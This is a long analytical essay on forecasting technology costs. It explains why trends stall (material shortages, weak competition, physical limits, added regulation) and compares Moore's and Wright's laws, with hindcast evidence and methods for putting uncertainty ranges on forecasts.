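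Solar costs stalled because of a shortage of polysilicon, the purified silicon that goes into most solar cells. On 1 January 2004 Germany raised the price it guaranteed for solar electricity, and installations there more than quadrupled that year. Polysilicon makers, who had always sold mainly to chipmakers, were slow to respond because they had invested heavily before a slump in the chip industry in 1998 and feared doing so again. Most buyers would not sign long-term contracts with large prepayments until 2005, and a new plant then took 18 to 24 months to build. The average spot price of polysilicon rose from $28 a kilogram in 2003 to $360 in 2008.

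In 2003 a solar module used about 14 grams of silicon per watt, which cost $0.39 at $28 a kilogram, or about an eighth of the module's price. By 2005 makers had cut their use to 10 grams per watt, but at the 2008 spot price those 10 grams would have cost $3.60, about as much as the whole module sold for a watt. Few makers can have paid that. According to MIT Technology Review's *Solar Costs Heading Down* (2008), they mostly bought at lower contract prices, and silicon made up as much as a third of a panel's cost.

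New supply ended the polysilicon shortage, helped by a sudden fall in demand. Extra capacity started up in 2008. That September, the financial crisis cut funding for large projects, and Spain, which installed 2.5 gigawatts of solar in 2008, was about to cap subsidised plants at 0.5 gigawatts a year. The price of polysilicon fell from about $375 a kilogram in August to $165 in December, and to under $60 by the second half of 2009.

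The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008) expected silicon to become cheaper soon because producers were finally adding capacity, while an industry expert quoted in Navaro's *PV Prices Rising* predicted no cheap modules "in the near term". The forecast based on plants under construction was right, and module prices fell by more than 30% in 2009.

The stall had no lasting effect on the price. Extending the 1980–2004 trend gives a price of $2.68 for 2009, and the actual price was only 4% higher. The price was below the trend by 2010 and less than a third of it by 2022. Factories probably kept improving throughout the shortage while expensive silicon hid the gains. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, give good evidence for this. They wrote the cost of a watt as the sum of silicon, other materials and costs that depend on plant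 size, divided by the module's efficiency and the factory's yield. They then calculated how much each variable contributed to the fall in cost from $4.08 in 2001 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Larger plants accounted for 36% of the fall, as the typical factory grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts a year. The price of silicon accounted for only 3%, because it was back near its old level by 2012.

A later polysilicon shortage had much less effect on module prices. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency, shows polysilicon rising from $11 a kilogram in 2020 to almost $39 in 2022. Gapminder's module price still fell over those two years, from $0.32 to $0.26. The rise in polysilicon prices was much smaller than the one before 2008, and modules needed less silicon. The figures in Kavlak and colleagues'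 study imply about 5 grams per watt by 2012.

### Prices that sellers can hold above cost

A price can also stop falling, even as production gets cheaper, if no competitor forces the seller to pass on the savings. DNA sequencing is the best-documented example, though the evidence that weak competition caused its slowdown is circumstantial.

From 2001, NHGRI, the American government's genome research institute, tracked what its sequencing centres spent per human-sized genome. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* republishes the figures, which fall from $95 million in 2001 to about $3 million in January 2008. That month the data switch from the older Sanger method to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once, and the cost fell to about $750,000 within months. Illumina (2025), which sells most of these machines, puts the price of a genome at about $20,000 in 2010, $1,000 in 2015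 and $200 in 2025.

Sequencing costs may well have stalled for a time, which a comparison of only the first and last figures would miss. Hernandez (2018), in *An Orthogonal Approach to Genome Sequencing*, reported that the fall in costs had plateaued over the previous few years, and that experts thought competition had slowed too. Illumina had about 70% of the market for sequencers by 2014 and its machines produced 90% of the world's DNA data, according to *Will long-read sequencing technologies replace short-read sequencing technologies*. The business magazine *Worth* also links the plateau to Illumina's dominance, and notes that American regulators blocked Illumina's purchase of a smaller rival.

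The other explanation is that sequencing costs collapsed after 2008 because one method replaced another, which can happen only once, so a slower rate was bound to follow. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the timing of the recovery supports the competition explanation. *Séquençage d’ADN, la fin d’un quasi-monopole ?* (2023) described serious competition from both new and established companies, with a $100 genome in sight. In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026), one of the newer companies, announced a $60 genome.

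These prices are not directly comparable with the older costs. A seller's advertised price usually covers only the chemicals and other consumables. NHGRI's figure, which was about $500 when the series ended in May 2022, also includes labour, administration, and instruments written off over three years. So part of the apparent drop from $500 to $60 comes from counting fewer costs.

Strong demand can have the same effect as a monopoly when supply is slow to grow, as with gas turbines today. Dardour and colleagues report that demand exceeded Western manufacturing capacity in 2025. Delivery times for many models reached five to seven years, and the capital cost of a new combined-cycle gas plant roughly doubled, to more than $2,000 per kilowatt in some markets. This kind of shortage can end as the silicon shortage did, but the turbine backlog means a much longer wait for buyers.

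In 2025 Chinese makers were again often selling solar modules close to or below cost, and by the end of the year they had little room to cut prices further. In the first quarter of 2026 module prices rose by 5% to 14%, depending on the type. A forecaster who extrapolates from 2022–2025 prices would be projecting the effects of a price war as well as the technology trend.

### A physical limit

Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 33 megahertz in 1990 and 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004. No mainstream desktop processor reached 4 gigahertz until 2011, and the fastest in 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz. If clock speeds had kept growing at the 1990–2004 rate, they would have passed 2,000 gigahertz by 2024.

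Heat stopped the trend. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. When manufacturers made a transistor 30% smaller in each direction, its capacitance fell by 30% and it could switch about 1.4 times as fast. If they also cut the voltage by 30%, its power halved, since 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 is about 0.5. Its area halved too, so the chip gave off no more heat per square millimetre than before, and the extra speed was free.

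By the mid-2000s manufacturers could not lower the voltage much further, because transistors designed to work at very low voltages leak too much current when they are off. Without the voltage cut, each new generation would multiply a transistor's power use by 0.7 (capacitance) × 1 (voltage squared) × 1.4 (frequency), or about 1. Each transistor would then use as much power as before in half the space, doubling the heat per square millimetre, so designers held the frequency down.

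This stall has lasted more than 20 years. New supply and new competitors can't fix a limit of this kind, so the stall ends only if someone finds a different way to do the job, as designers did by running many processors in parallel.

Hard disks also reached a physical limit, but no equally good alternative was ready. Makers increased capacity by shrinking the magnetic grains that store each bit. Very small grains lose their magnetisation at room temperature, and more stable materials need a stronger magnetic field than the writing head can produce. Heat-assisted recording gets around this by heating the spot with a laser as the head writes. In 2013, *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* already listed difficulties in moving to this method as a disruption to the old trend, along with the 2011 floods in Thailand, which closed factories that made a large share of the world's drives.

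The same post attributes about three-quarters of the fall in price per gigabyte to density. Before 2009, density grew by 0.3 a year on the logarithmic scale, which implies that the price fell by about 32% a year. The newest drive in April 2013 cost 6.7 cents per gigabyte. In July 2025 Seagate put its 30-terabyte drive, which uses heat-assisted recording, on general sale for about $600, or 2 cents per gigabyte, a fall of about 9% a year since 2013. At the old rate, a gigabyte would have cost well under a tenth of a cent by 2025.

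Unlike solar module prices, hard disk prices never returned to their old trend, even after factories recovered from the floods. A forecaster who blamed the whole disruption on the floods would have wrongly expected prices to return to that trend.

### Added requirements and shrinking production

American regulators added safety requirements for nuclear plants through the 1970s, and more after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Many reactors were half-built at the time, so owners had to change designs, redo work and pay interest for longer. Forecasters kept missing the effect, and Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

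The trend has not reversed. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than double the original budget. Farmer and Lafond's chart includes Hinkley Point C in Britain at its agreed price of about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour and its planned opening date of 2023. The plant was still under construction in 2026.

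The effect of regulation on nuclear construction costs is hard to separate from the effect of a collapse in orders. American utilities stopped ordering reactors at the end of the 1970s, and regulators issued no construction permit for a new one between 1979 and 2012, so the engineers and suppliers who knew how to build them moved to other work. Higher costs and falling orders reinforced each other. South Korea kept building similar reactors one after another, and its reported construction costs fell, which suggests that steady production matters as well as regulation.

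Little evidence exists on how costs generally behave when production shrinks. Nagy and colleagues say that annual production rarely falls much in their 62 series, so their hindcasts hardly test this situation. Hard disks are a possible case, since yearly sales fell from about 650 million drives in 2010 to little more than 120 million in 2024 as laptops switched to flash memory. But each drive held far more, so production kept growing when measured in gigabytes sold.

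No stall caused by added requirements ended by itself in the cases here. It is safer to treat the added costs as permanent unless a government repeals the requirements or someone finds a cheaper way to meet them.

### The component and the service

Buyers usually want a service, such as a calculation or a kilowatt-hour of electricity, rather than a component for its own sake. The cost of a component can stall while the service keeps getting cheaper.

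Clock speed is the clearest case of a trend that stalled, around 2005, while computing kept getting cheaper because chips did more operations per clock cycle. Nvidia's H100 chip runs at a little under 2 gigahertz, slower than a desktop processor from 2004, but performs around half a million operations per cycle.

The replacement doesn't work equally well for every use. If a fraction s of a program's work has to happen in sequence, then running the rest on N processors makes the program faster by a factor of

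1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If 10% of a program's work must run step by step, a thousand processors make it 9.9 times as fast as one processor does, and even a million can't make it more than 10 times as fast. If that share is 0.1%, a thousand processors make it 500 times as fast. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to split among processors, so AI gained a great deal from parallel chips. Programs that must work step by step gained much less, and the stall in clock speed affected them directly.

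Coal is an older example. The usual explanation for its trendless price is that miners became more productive but had to dig poorer or deeper deposits. Prices can still swing sharply in the short term. Australian export coal passed $400 a tonne in 2022 and traded near $100 in 2025. But American power plants turned about 4% of coal's energy into electricity in 1900 and about 30% by 1960, so a tonne of coal produced more than seven times as much electricity and the fuel cost of a kilowatt-hour fell in proportion. Efficiency then stalled too, and American coal plants still convert only about a third of coal's energy on average.

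Conversely, a component can improve while the service stalls. Dardour and colleagues found that the cost of building a large solar plant fell in 2025 for the fifteenth year in a row, by 6%, to $667 per kilowatt, but the levelized cost of the electricity was flat at $44 per megawatt-hour. New plants produced 17.4% of their theoretical maximum output in 2024 and 16.5% in 2025, partly because developers were building in less sunny places, so each kilowatt generated about 5% less. That offset most of the saving from cheaper construction, and higher financing costs in China offset the remainder. The levelized cost had also risen by 0.6% the year before, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. If 2023 turns out to be the low, the 2026 figure will determine whether solar electricity has stalled under the three-year rule, despite cheaper panels.

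### A checklist for any cost trend

1. Name the service that buyers want, and chart its cost next to the component's. If the two diverge, forecast the service and treat the component as one part of its cost.

2. Check the data around the flat years for a change of source, unit or product mix. A new low at a join between two sources needs support from a third.

3. Break the cost into parts, and multiply the quantity of each input by its price. If one input explains the flat years, look at the improvement in everything else, which will probably show up in the price when the shortage ends.

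4. For a scarce input, find out how long a new plant takes to build and whether anyone has signed a contract to pay for it. Count the years from the signing and not from the first price rise.

5. Compare the price with independent estimates of what the product costs to make. A wide margin leaves room for a fall when competitors arrive. A price at or below cost often means a flat or rising price later, even if factories keep improving.

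6. Check how much of the market the largest seller holds, and whether a rival already has a product on sale. A rival's announcement is weaker evidence than a delivery.

7. If the limit is physical, look for another way to provide the same service, and ask which uses can switch to it. If no alternative is on sale, assume the slow rate will continue.

8. List the requirements that governments or customers have added since the trend began. Assume they will stay.

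9. Check whether annual production is still growing, and try more than one unit, since units sold and total capacity sold can move in opposite directions.

10. Decide what resuming would mean. After a temporary shortage, it is reasonable to expect the cost to return to its old trend line, as solar did within a year of the stall ending. After a physical limit, start from today's cost and use the recent rate, because a forecast that returns hard disks to their old line would now be too low by a factor of 30 or more.

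## Choosing between time and cumulative production as the predictor

A forecaster who expects a cost trend to continue has to choose whether to extrapolate it over time or over cumulative production. The choice greatly affects the forecast when a market matures.

### Two formulas and one identity

Write p for unit cost, z for cumulative production and t for years from today. The general form of Moore's law is

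log p(t) = log p(0) + μt,

and Wright's law is

log p(t) = log p(0) + ω log(z(t)/z(0)).

Both μ and ω are negative for an improving technology. The learning rate is 1 − 2^ω, so ω = −0.5 means each doubling of cumulative production cuts unit cost by 29%.

Now suppose that cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, so that log(z(t)/z(0)) = rt. Putting this into Wright's law gives

log p(t) = log p(0) + ωrt,

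which is Moore's law with μ = ωr. This is Sahal's identity. For example, if μ = −0.2 (a fall of 18% a year) and r = 0.4 (growth of 49% a year), then ω must be −0.5. A longer record of the same kind would not help to separate the two laws.

Lafond and colleagues checked the identity by estimating the three numbers separately for 51 products. Five of these products show how well the identity holds and where it fails.

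| Product | μ | r | ω | ω × r | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.498 | 0.582 | −0.849 | −0.494 | 44% |
| Solar modules | −0.121 | 0.318 | −0.380 | −0.121 | 23% |
| Primary aluminium | −0.022 | 0.092 | −0.206 | −0.019 | 13% |
| Wind turbines | −0.038 | 0.357 | −0.071 | −0.025 | 5% |
| Milk | −0.020 | 0.007 | −2.591 | −0.018 | 83% |

The match is poorer for wind turbines because their cumulative production grew very unevenly, and the identity assumes steady growth. Milk output hardly grew, so the calculation divides a 2% yearly gain by a growth rate of 0.7% and produces an absurd learning rate, with costs falling 83% for each doubling of cumulative production. When production grows slowly, the learning rate may reflect little more than a time trend.

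Cumulative production often grows steadily because it is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this smoothing. If annual output grows by about 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the formula gives a standard deviation of only about 2 points for the growth of cumulative production. On a log scale, cumulative production then rises in almost a straight line over time, which makes the two predictors hard to tell apart.

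Most production records begin after the product was first made, so cumulative production also has to include an estimate of earlier output. Lafond and colleagues estimated it by dividing the first recorded year's output by the growth rate of output. If that year's output was 100 units and output grows by 10% a year, makers had already produced about 1,000 units before then. A forecaster who leaves these out would calculate that cumulative production rose from 100 to 210 units in the second year, when it actually rose by 10%, from 1,100 to 1,210. The forecaster would then estimate a learning rate that is far too low.

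### What the hindcasts found

Nagy and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing six hypotheses on 62 technologies. They made hindcasts from every possible starting year and measured the errors on a logarithmic scale.

| Hypothesis | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best forecasts |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
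| Moore | Time | Close behind, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Good fit to the past, large and erratic forecast errors |

The differences between the laws were small, though Moore's law was on the borderline of being significantly worse than Wright's at the 5% level. Errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between laws.

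Nagy and colleagues dropped the Nordhaus hypothesis from their final comparison because it forecast so badly, although it seems the most realistic, since both time and production probably matter. Sahal's identity explains the bad forecasts. When production grows steadily, the data can't be used to separate the effects of the two predictors. In the example with μ = −0.2 and r = 0.4, a time trend of −0.1 a year and an exponent of −0.25 fit the past exactly. So do a time trend of +0.2 and an exponent of −1, under which costs would rise every year if production stopped. A little noise in the data determines which pair a regression produces, and the pairs give very different forecasts once production growth changes.

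An earlier test favoured Wright's law much more strongly. In the working paper *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, whose journal version appeared in 2008, Alberth forecast costs a given number of doublings ahead instead of years. Lafond and colleagues, who cite the journal version, report that it found the experience curve "vastly superior" to a time trend. Alberth concentrated on technologies whose production was still growing, and acknowledges that all of them had succeeded to some degree. This choice of technologies and the use of doublings may explain much of the disagreement with later work.

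Two of Alberth's other findings are useful whichever law a forecaster chooses. Giving more weight to recent data usually reduced forecast bias. Also, forecasts with little bias on a logarithmic scale underestimated average costs in monetary terms. If a forecast is $50 and the actual cost is equally likely to be $25 or $100, the errors cancel on a logarithmic scale, but the average cost is $62.50.

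Lafond and colleagues tested the two laws again on their 51 products. They fitted each law to six years of data, forecast up to 20 years ahead, then moved the window forward a year and repeated the process. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and the two laws' forecast errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size. For solar modules, the yearly variation that Wright's law left unexplained was 0.145 on the logarithmic scale, against 0.153 for Moore's law. Wright's law did clearly better for titanium sponge, whose annual output varied widely (0.075 against 0.099), and worse for hard disks (0.364 against 0.314).

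The titanium result fits the theory. If Wright's law is true, uneven production makes the learning rate easier to estimate, because the forecaster can see how costs respond in fast and slow years. Production of most products is too steady for this. The agreement with Nagy and colleagues is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both tests draw mainly on the same database.

### The advantage that hindcasts give Wright's law

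Wright's law won narrowly, but all three tests used production figures that a forecaster would not have had. A Wright's law forecast for 2031 requires an estimate of cumulative production in 2031, whereas researchers running a hindcast look up the actual figure. Lafond and colleagues state that they assume future production is known. Moore's law requires only the date.

If a forecaster overestimates future cumulative production by a factor of two, the forecast includes one doubling too many, and the forecast cost is too low by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20%, the forecast would be $80 when the right figure is $100. Overestimating production by a factor of four would give $64. These errors add to those that the hindcasts measured, and they could easily eliminate a narrow advantage in accuracy for cumulative production.

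Forecasters also have to decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main types use different materials and manufacturing processes, and Chinese and Western makers may learn separately. Suppose buyers order only one type, and total cumulative production rises 16-fold, or four doublings. If both types follow one shared learning curve with a 20% learning rate, the other type's cost would fall from $100 to $41 even though no more of it had been made. If they learn separately, its cost would stay at $100. Atouife and Jenkins also point out that installation may depend on local experience, so a country with few projects may not benefit from projects elsewhere. They recommend running several versions of the learning curve because plausible choices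 give widely different costs.

### Whether production causes the fall

Forecasting from a correlation works as long as whatever caused it stays the same. If a government subsidises production or a market collapses, the forecaster needs to know whether more production causes costs to fall.

One difficulty is reverse causality, which means here that cheaper products sell more. The economist William Nordhaus set out the problem in a small model, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate. With Δ for the change from one period to the next and q for the amount produced in a period, the model has two equations:

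Δlog p = −a − bΔlog z

Δlog q = −εΔlog p + d

The first describes costs. Here a is the progress that comes with time, and b is the true effect of production experience. The second describes demand, where ε measures how strongly buyers respond to lower prices and d is the growth in demand from other causes. When production grows steadily, q and z grow at the same rate, and a simple regression of cost on cumulative production finds the exponent

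ω = −(a + bd) / (aε + d).

Barring coincidence, this equals −b, the true learning effect, only if a is zero. Suppose two industries both have ε = 1 and d = 0.2. In the first, cost falls only with time (a = 0.2, b = 0). In the second, it falls only with production (a = 0, b = 0.5). In both, on the logarithmic scale, cost falls by 0.2 a year and production grows by 0.4, so the regression gives an exponent of −0.5. A forecaster would estimate a learning rate of 29% for both industries, although production does not lower cost in the first.

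If outside demand stops growing, so that d falls to zero, costs in the first industry keep falling at the old rate, and lower prices keep sales growing. In the second, each year's percentage improvement is smaller than the last, because slower sales growth slows learning, which in turn holds back sales.

Some technologies improve with little or no production. According to Lafond and colleagues, Funk and Magee (2015) found significant improvement in technologies that had accumulated little production experience. Magee and others (2016) found that costs still fell exponentially in fields where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. Research is the obvious explanation. A forecaster who used only cumulative production would have missed these gains.

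#### Evidence from the Second World War

To separate the two effects, researchers need production to rise and fall for reasons unrelated to cost. American military production during the Second World War comes close. Battlefield needs determined most orders, and a War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory." Output also rose quickly and then fell, so cumulative production was not just a stand-in for time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output dropped sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per vehicle continued to fall.

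Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer collected three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products. The third has price indices for contracts in ten parts of the War Department, seven of which they used in the main regression. For each dataset, they estimated how the change in cost depended on the change in cumulative production, with and without a time trend. The table converts their exponents into learning rates.

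| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of cost fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience mattered in all three sets, but less than regressions without a time trend suggested. For unit costs and contract prices, adding time to the regression reduced the estimated learning rate by more than 40%. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports that time and experience contributed "in roughly similar proportions".

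The labour results are the most reliable. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappeared when Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer allowed each series its own time trend, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the original result. They also had to guess each product's total output before the war. With other guesses, time often accounted for a larger share of the fall in costs, but that share stayed below about 70% unless the guesses were implausible.

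The study also can't identify what caused either effect, because it has no monthly data on research spending and some of the gains in labour hours may reflect new machinery that factories installed during the war. Earlier studies of single factories have mixed results. An analysis of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant found that productivity stopped improving when production shrank, which contradicts the pattern in the M-20 and in the wider data.

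Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, whereas solar modules and computer chips change with each generation. Even so, the wartime data are the best available evidence on causation, and they rule out a general rule that costs fall entirely because of time or entirely because of production. The shares of 33% to 60% don't transfer directly to other products, because they depend on how fast production grew during the war. For a modern product without better evidence, a reasonable starting point is to attribute half of the past cost decline to time and half to production.

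### When production growth changes

Take the earlier case, with μ = −0.2, r = 0.4 and ω = −0.5, and suppose that r drops to 0.1. After five years, Moore's law gives

e^(−0.2 × 5) = 37% of today's cost,

while Wright's law gives

e^(−0.5 × 0.1 × 5) = 78%.

The table adds two ways of combining time and production. All four fit the past equally well.

| How the forecaster explains the past | Time trend per year | ω | Cost after five years, r stays at 0.4 | Cost after five years, r drops to 0.1 |
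|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only (Moore) | −0.2 | 0 | 37% | 37% |
| Production only (Wright) | 0 | −0.5 | 37% | 78% |
| Half each | −0.1 | −0.25 | 37% | 54% |
| An overfitted mixture | +0.2 | −1 | 37% | 165% |

The growth rate of cumulative production, r, is annual output divided by everything made so far. At r = 0.4, each year's output is about 40% of the existing total, so for r to fall to 0.1 at once, annual output would have to fall by 75%.

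Suppose instead that annual output stays at its current level. Cumulative production triples over five years, and under Wright's law cost falls to 58% of today's level. Over the next five years, cumulative production rises only from three to five times today's total, and cost falls by a further 23%. A forecaster who sees zero growth in annual output and sets r to zero would wrongly predict that costs stop falling immediately.

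Under Wright's law, flat annual output slows the decline in cost but does not stall it. Cumulative production still grows, so cost keeps falling, though by less each year.

#### Production usually follows an S-curve

A slowdown in production is normal for a successful technology. Sales grow quickly while few people own the product, then more slowly as the market fills up, which gives an S-curve. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their curves have much the same shape. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, gives the growth rate at each point on the curve as

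growth rate = k × (1 − (Y/L)^β),

where k is the initial growth rate, Y is the current level of use, L is the level at which use will saturate, and β is about 2/3. At 5% of the final level, growth has already slipped to 86% of its initial rate. It is 60% at a quarter of the final level, 37% at the halfway point and 7% at nine-tenths.

For a long-lasting product, the number in use is close to cumulative production until the first units wear out. With k = 0.4 and ω = −0.5, Wright's law implies that cost falls by about 16% a year when use is at 5% of its final level, 11% at a quarter, 7% at half and just over 1% at nine-tenths. Moore's law, fitted to the early years, would still give 18%. Both laws would have passed every test on early data, but the costs forecast by Moore's law would fall steadily further below those forecast by Wright's.

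Wagenvoort estimates that solar power has reached about 2% of its final level (range 0.3% to 14%) and wind power about 43% (range 12% to 63%). At the central estimates, solar has lost only about 8% of its initial growth rate, while wind has lost 57%. The two laws should therefore give similar forecasts for solar for some years, unless solar is near the top of its range.

For wind, the two predictors already give very different forecasts. Wagenvoort's median forecast has wind output rising from just over 2 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2024 to about 5 trillion in 2050, a factor of about 2.4. If cumulative production grows by the same factor, the Wright's law exponent that Lafond and colleagues estimated for wind turbines implies a 2050 cost of about 94% of the 2024 level, while their time trend implies 37%. Replacing worn-out turbines would add to production, but even doubling the growth factor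 would only lower the 94% to about 90%. With 2.4-fold growth, even the 15% learning rate that Bolinger and colleagues found for American wind power gives about 81%.

#### How far to trust a production forecast

Wagenvoort and colleagues report that their forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual level, even when made decades ahead from 5% of the final level. With a learning rate of 20%, a factor of two in cumulative production changes the cost forecast by only 20% to 25%, which is small compared with the gap between the laws for wind. If forecasters can match that accuracy in practice, needing a production forecast is a much smaller disadvantage for Wright's law than it first appears.

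Forecasts may do worse than this. The 120 technologies had all reached at least 80% of their final level, so the sample leaves out any that buyers abandoned early. Individual forecasts can also be very uncertain. For example, the 90% range for solar output in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16, or four doublings. If cumulative production were equally uncertain, a learning rate of 23% would give a cost range of nearly a factor of three.

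Standard ways of fitting an S-curve also tend to place the final level too low. Wagenvoort, who developed a correction for this bias, found that it can persist even after 30% of the curve is visible. A forecaster who applies Wright's law to a fit with this bias will expect costs to level off too early. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, a 2026 paper in *Joule*, raises a broader objection for technologies whose growth depends on government support. In its hindcasts, measures designed for separate phases of growth did better than both fitted S-curve parameters and year-on-year trends.

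Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, describes S-curves as empirical regularities, not causal mechanisms, and warns against treating cumulative totals, yearly additions and market shares as interchangeable. Wright's law uses cumulative production, so a forecaster who has yearly additions must sum them, and one who has market shares also needs a forecast of market size to work out production.

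### A rule for choosing

The first step is to estimate how fast cumulative production will grow over the forecast period and compare that with the past. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the two laws is

gap = |ω| × |past r − future r| × years.

For solar modules, a fall in r from 0.32 to 0.25 over five years gives a gap of 0.38 × 0.07 × 5 = 0.13. That is less than the annual volatility of solar prices, 0.15, so the choice of predictor hardly matters. In the example where r drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the gap is 0.75, or a factor of 2.1.

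If the Moore's law and Wright's law forecasts differ by less than the usual error of a forecast that long, which depends on the volatility of the series, Moore's law is the better choice because it is almost as accurate and needs no production forecast. It is also better when production data are missing, when output has barely grown, or when most of the improvement happens in laboratories before anyone sells the product.

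If the gap is larger, the two forecasts are best treated as the ends of a range, with a central forecast that assigns half of the past decline to each law unless there is direct evidence for a different split. In the example, the central forecast is 54% of today's cost. Fixing the split in advance is better than estimating it by regression, because a short series with steady production growth contains almost no information about it. For AI, cumulative chip production and cumulative research effort take the place of z, so the gap depends mainly on whether spending keeps growing as it has.

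Forecasting the effect of a decision, such as a subsidy or an export ban, requires Wright's law, because Moore's law gives the same forecast whatever is decided. The forecaster should use only the part of the cost decline that production probably caused. With the half-and-half split, doubling cumulative production cuts cost by 16%, rather than the 29% that a simple experience curve suggests.

Small errors in the learning rate cause large errors in estimates of how much production it would take to reach a target price. With a learning rate of 20%, cumulative production has to grow 74-fold for cost to fall to a quarter of today's level. With 18% it has to grow 127-fold, and with 22% only 48-fold.

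## Putting a range on the forecast, flat spells included

Moore's law and Wright's law each give a single cost for each future year. A forecaster also needs to know how far off that figure could be and how likely the cost is to not fall at all. Farmer and Lafond worked out a range for forecasts based on time and tested it on the 53 improving technologies in their data.

### A trend whose shocks add up

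The usual way to fit Moore's law is to draw the best straight line through the logarithm of cost over time and treat each year's distance from the line as noise. A bad year then has no after-effects, because the forecast for the next year is back on the line.

Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead. Writing y for the logarithm of cost, the model is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock whose standard deviation is the volatility, K. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended. Suppose μ is −0.10 and a shortage adds a shock of +0.25. Log cost rises by 0.15, and the model expects the following year to be 0.10 below that new, higher level. After τ years,

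y(t + τ) = y(t) + μτ + (the sum of τ shocks),

so the shocks accumulate, and the possible error grows with the horizon even if the forecaster knows μ exactly.

The central forecast starts at the latest cost and repeats the average past change. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the record, because the costs in between cancel out. An unusual first or last year therefore shifts the whole forecast. Farmer and Lafond still found this random walk method more accurate on average than the fitted line, especially at short horizons.

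### Two sources of error

If the forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the bracket comes from future shocks. Each adds K² to the variance, so their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of the horizon. The τ²/m comes from error in the drift estimate. That estimate is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies any error in the estimate by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ².

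The two parts are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 10 + 3 = 13 with 33 past changes and 10 + 20 = 30 with only five. At a volatility of 0.15, a typical error is a factor of 1.7 with the long record and 2.3 with the short one.

A short record also gives a poor estimate of K. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With five past changes, this doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated K². With 33, the increase is only 7%.

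### Bad years that follow bad years

The formula assumes independent shocks, but cost increases tend to cluster. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1).

Here v is a fresh shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that repeats. Their preferred value, θ = 0.63, gives a correlation of 0.45 between one year's change and the next. Beyond the first few years, the variance rises by a factor of about

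(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²) = 1.9,

which makes the range about 38% wider on a logarithmic scale.

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in log price to estimate a mean of μ = −0.10 and a standard deviation of K = 0.15. The central forecast for ten years ahead is 37% of today's price. Allowing for autocorrelation widens the 95% range from 13–106% of today's price to 9–153%.

### What the hindcasts showed

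Farmer and Lafond used six consecutive years of costs at a time, which give five yearly changes, to forecast every later year in the record up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. To pool the errors, they divided each one by the estimated volatility of its series, since a 10% error is large for milk but trivial for transistors.

Squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but without autocorrelation the predicted errors were about half the size of the actual ones. Setting the autocorrelation parameter θ to 0.63 gave a good fit at almost every horizon, and the pooled errors had the predicted distribution.

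That value, 0.63, is higher than the individual series suggest. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from each series and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, which they rejected in tests as too low to explain the forecast errors. They attributed the gap to short series, in which θ is hard to measure. Another likely reason is that trends sometimes change, and this model can account for the resulting errors only through a larger θ. Lafond and colleagues later used 0.23 for the same model, which raises the variance by a factor of only 1.4. For a forecaster who worries about stalls, 0.63 is the safer choice because it matches errors that forecasters would have made.

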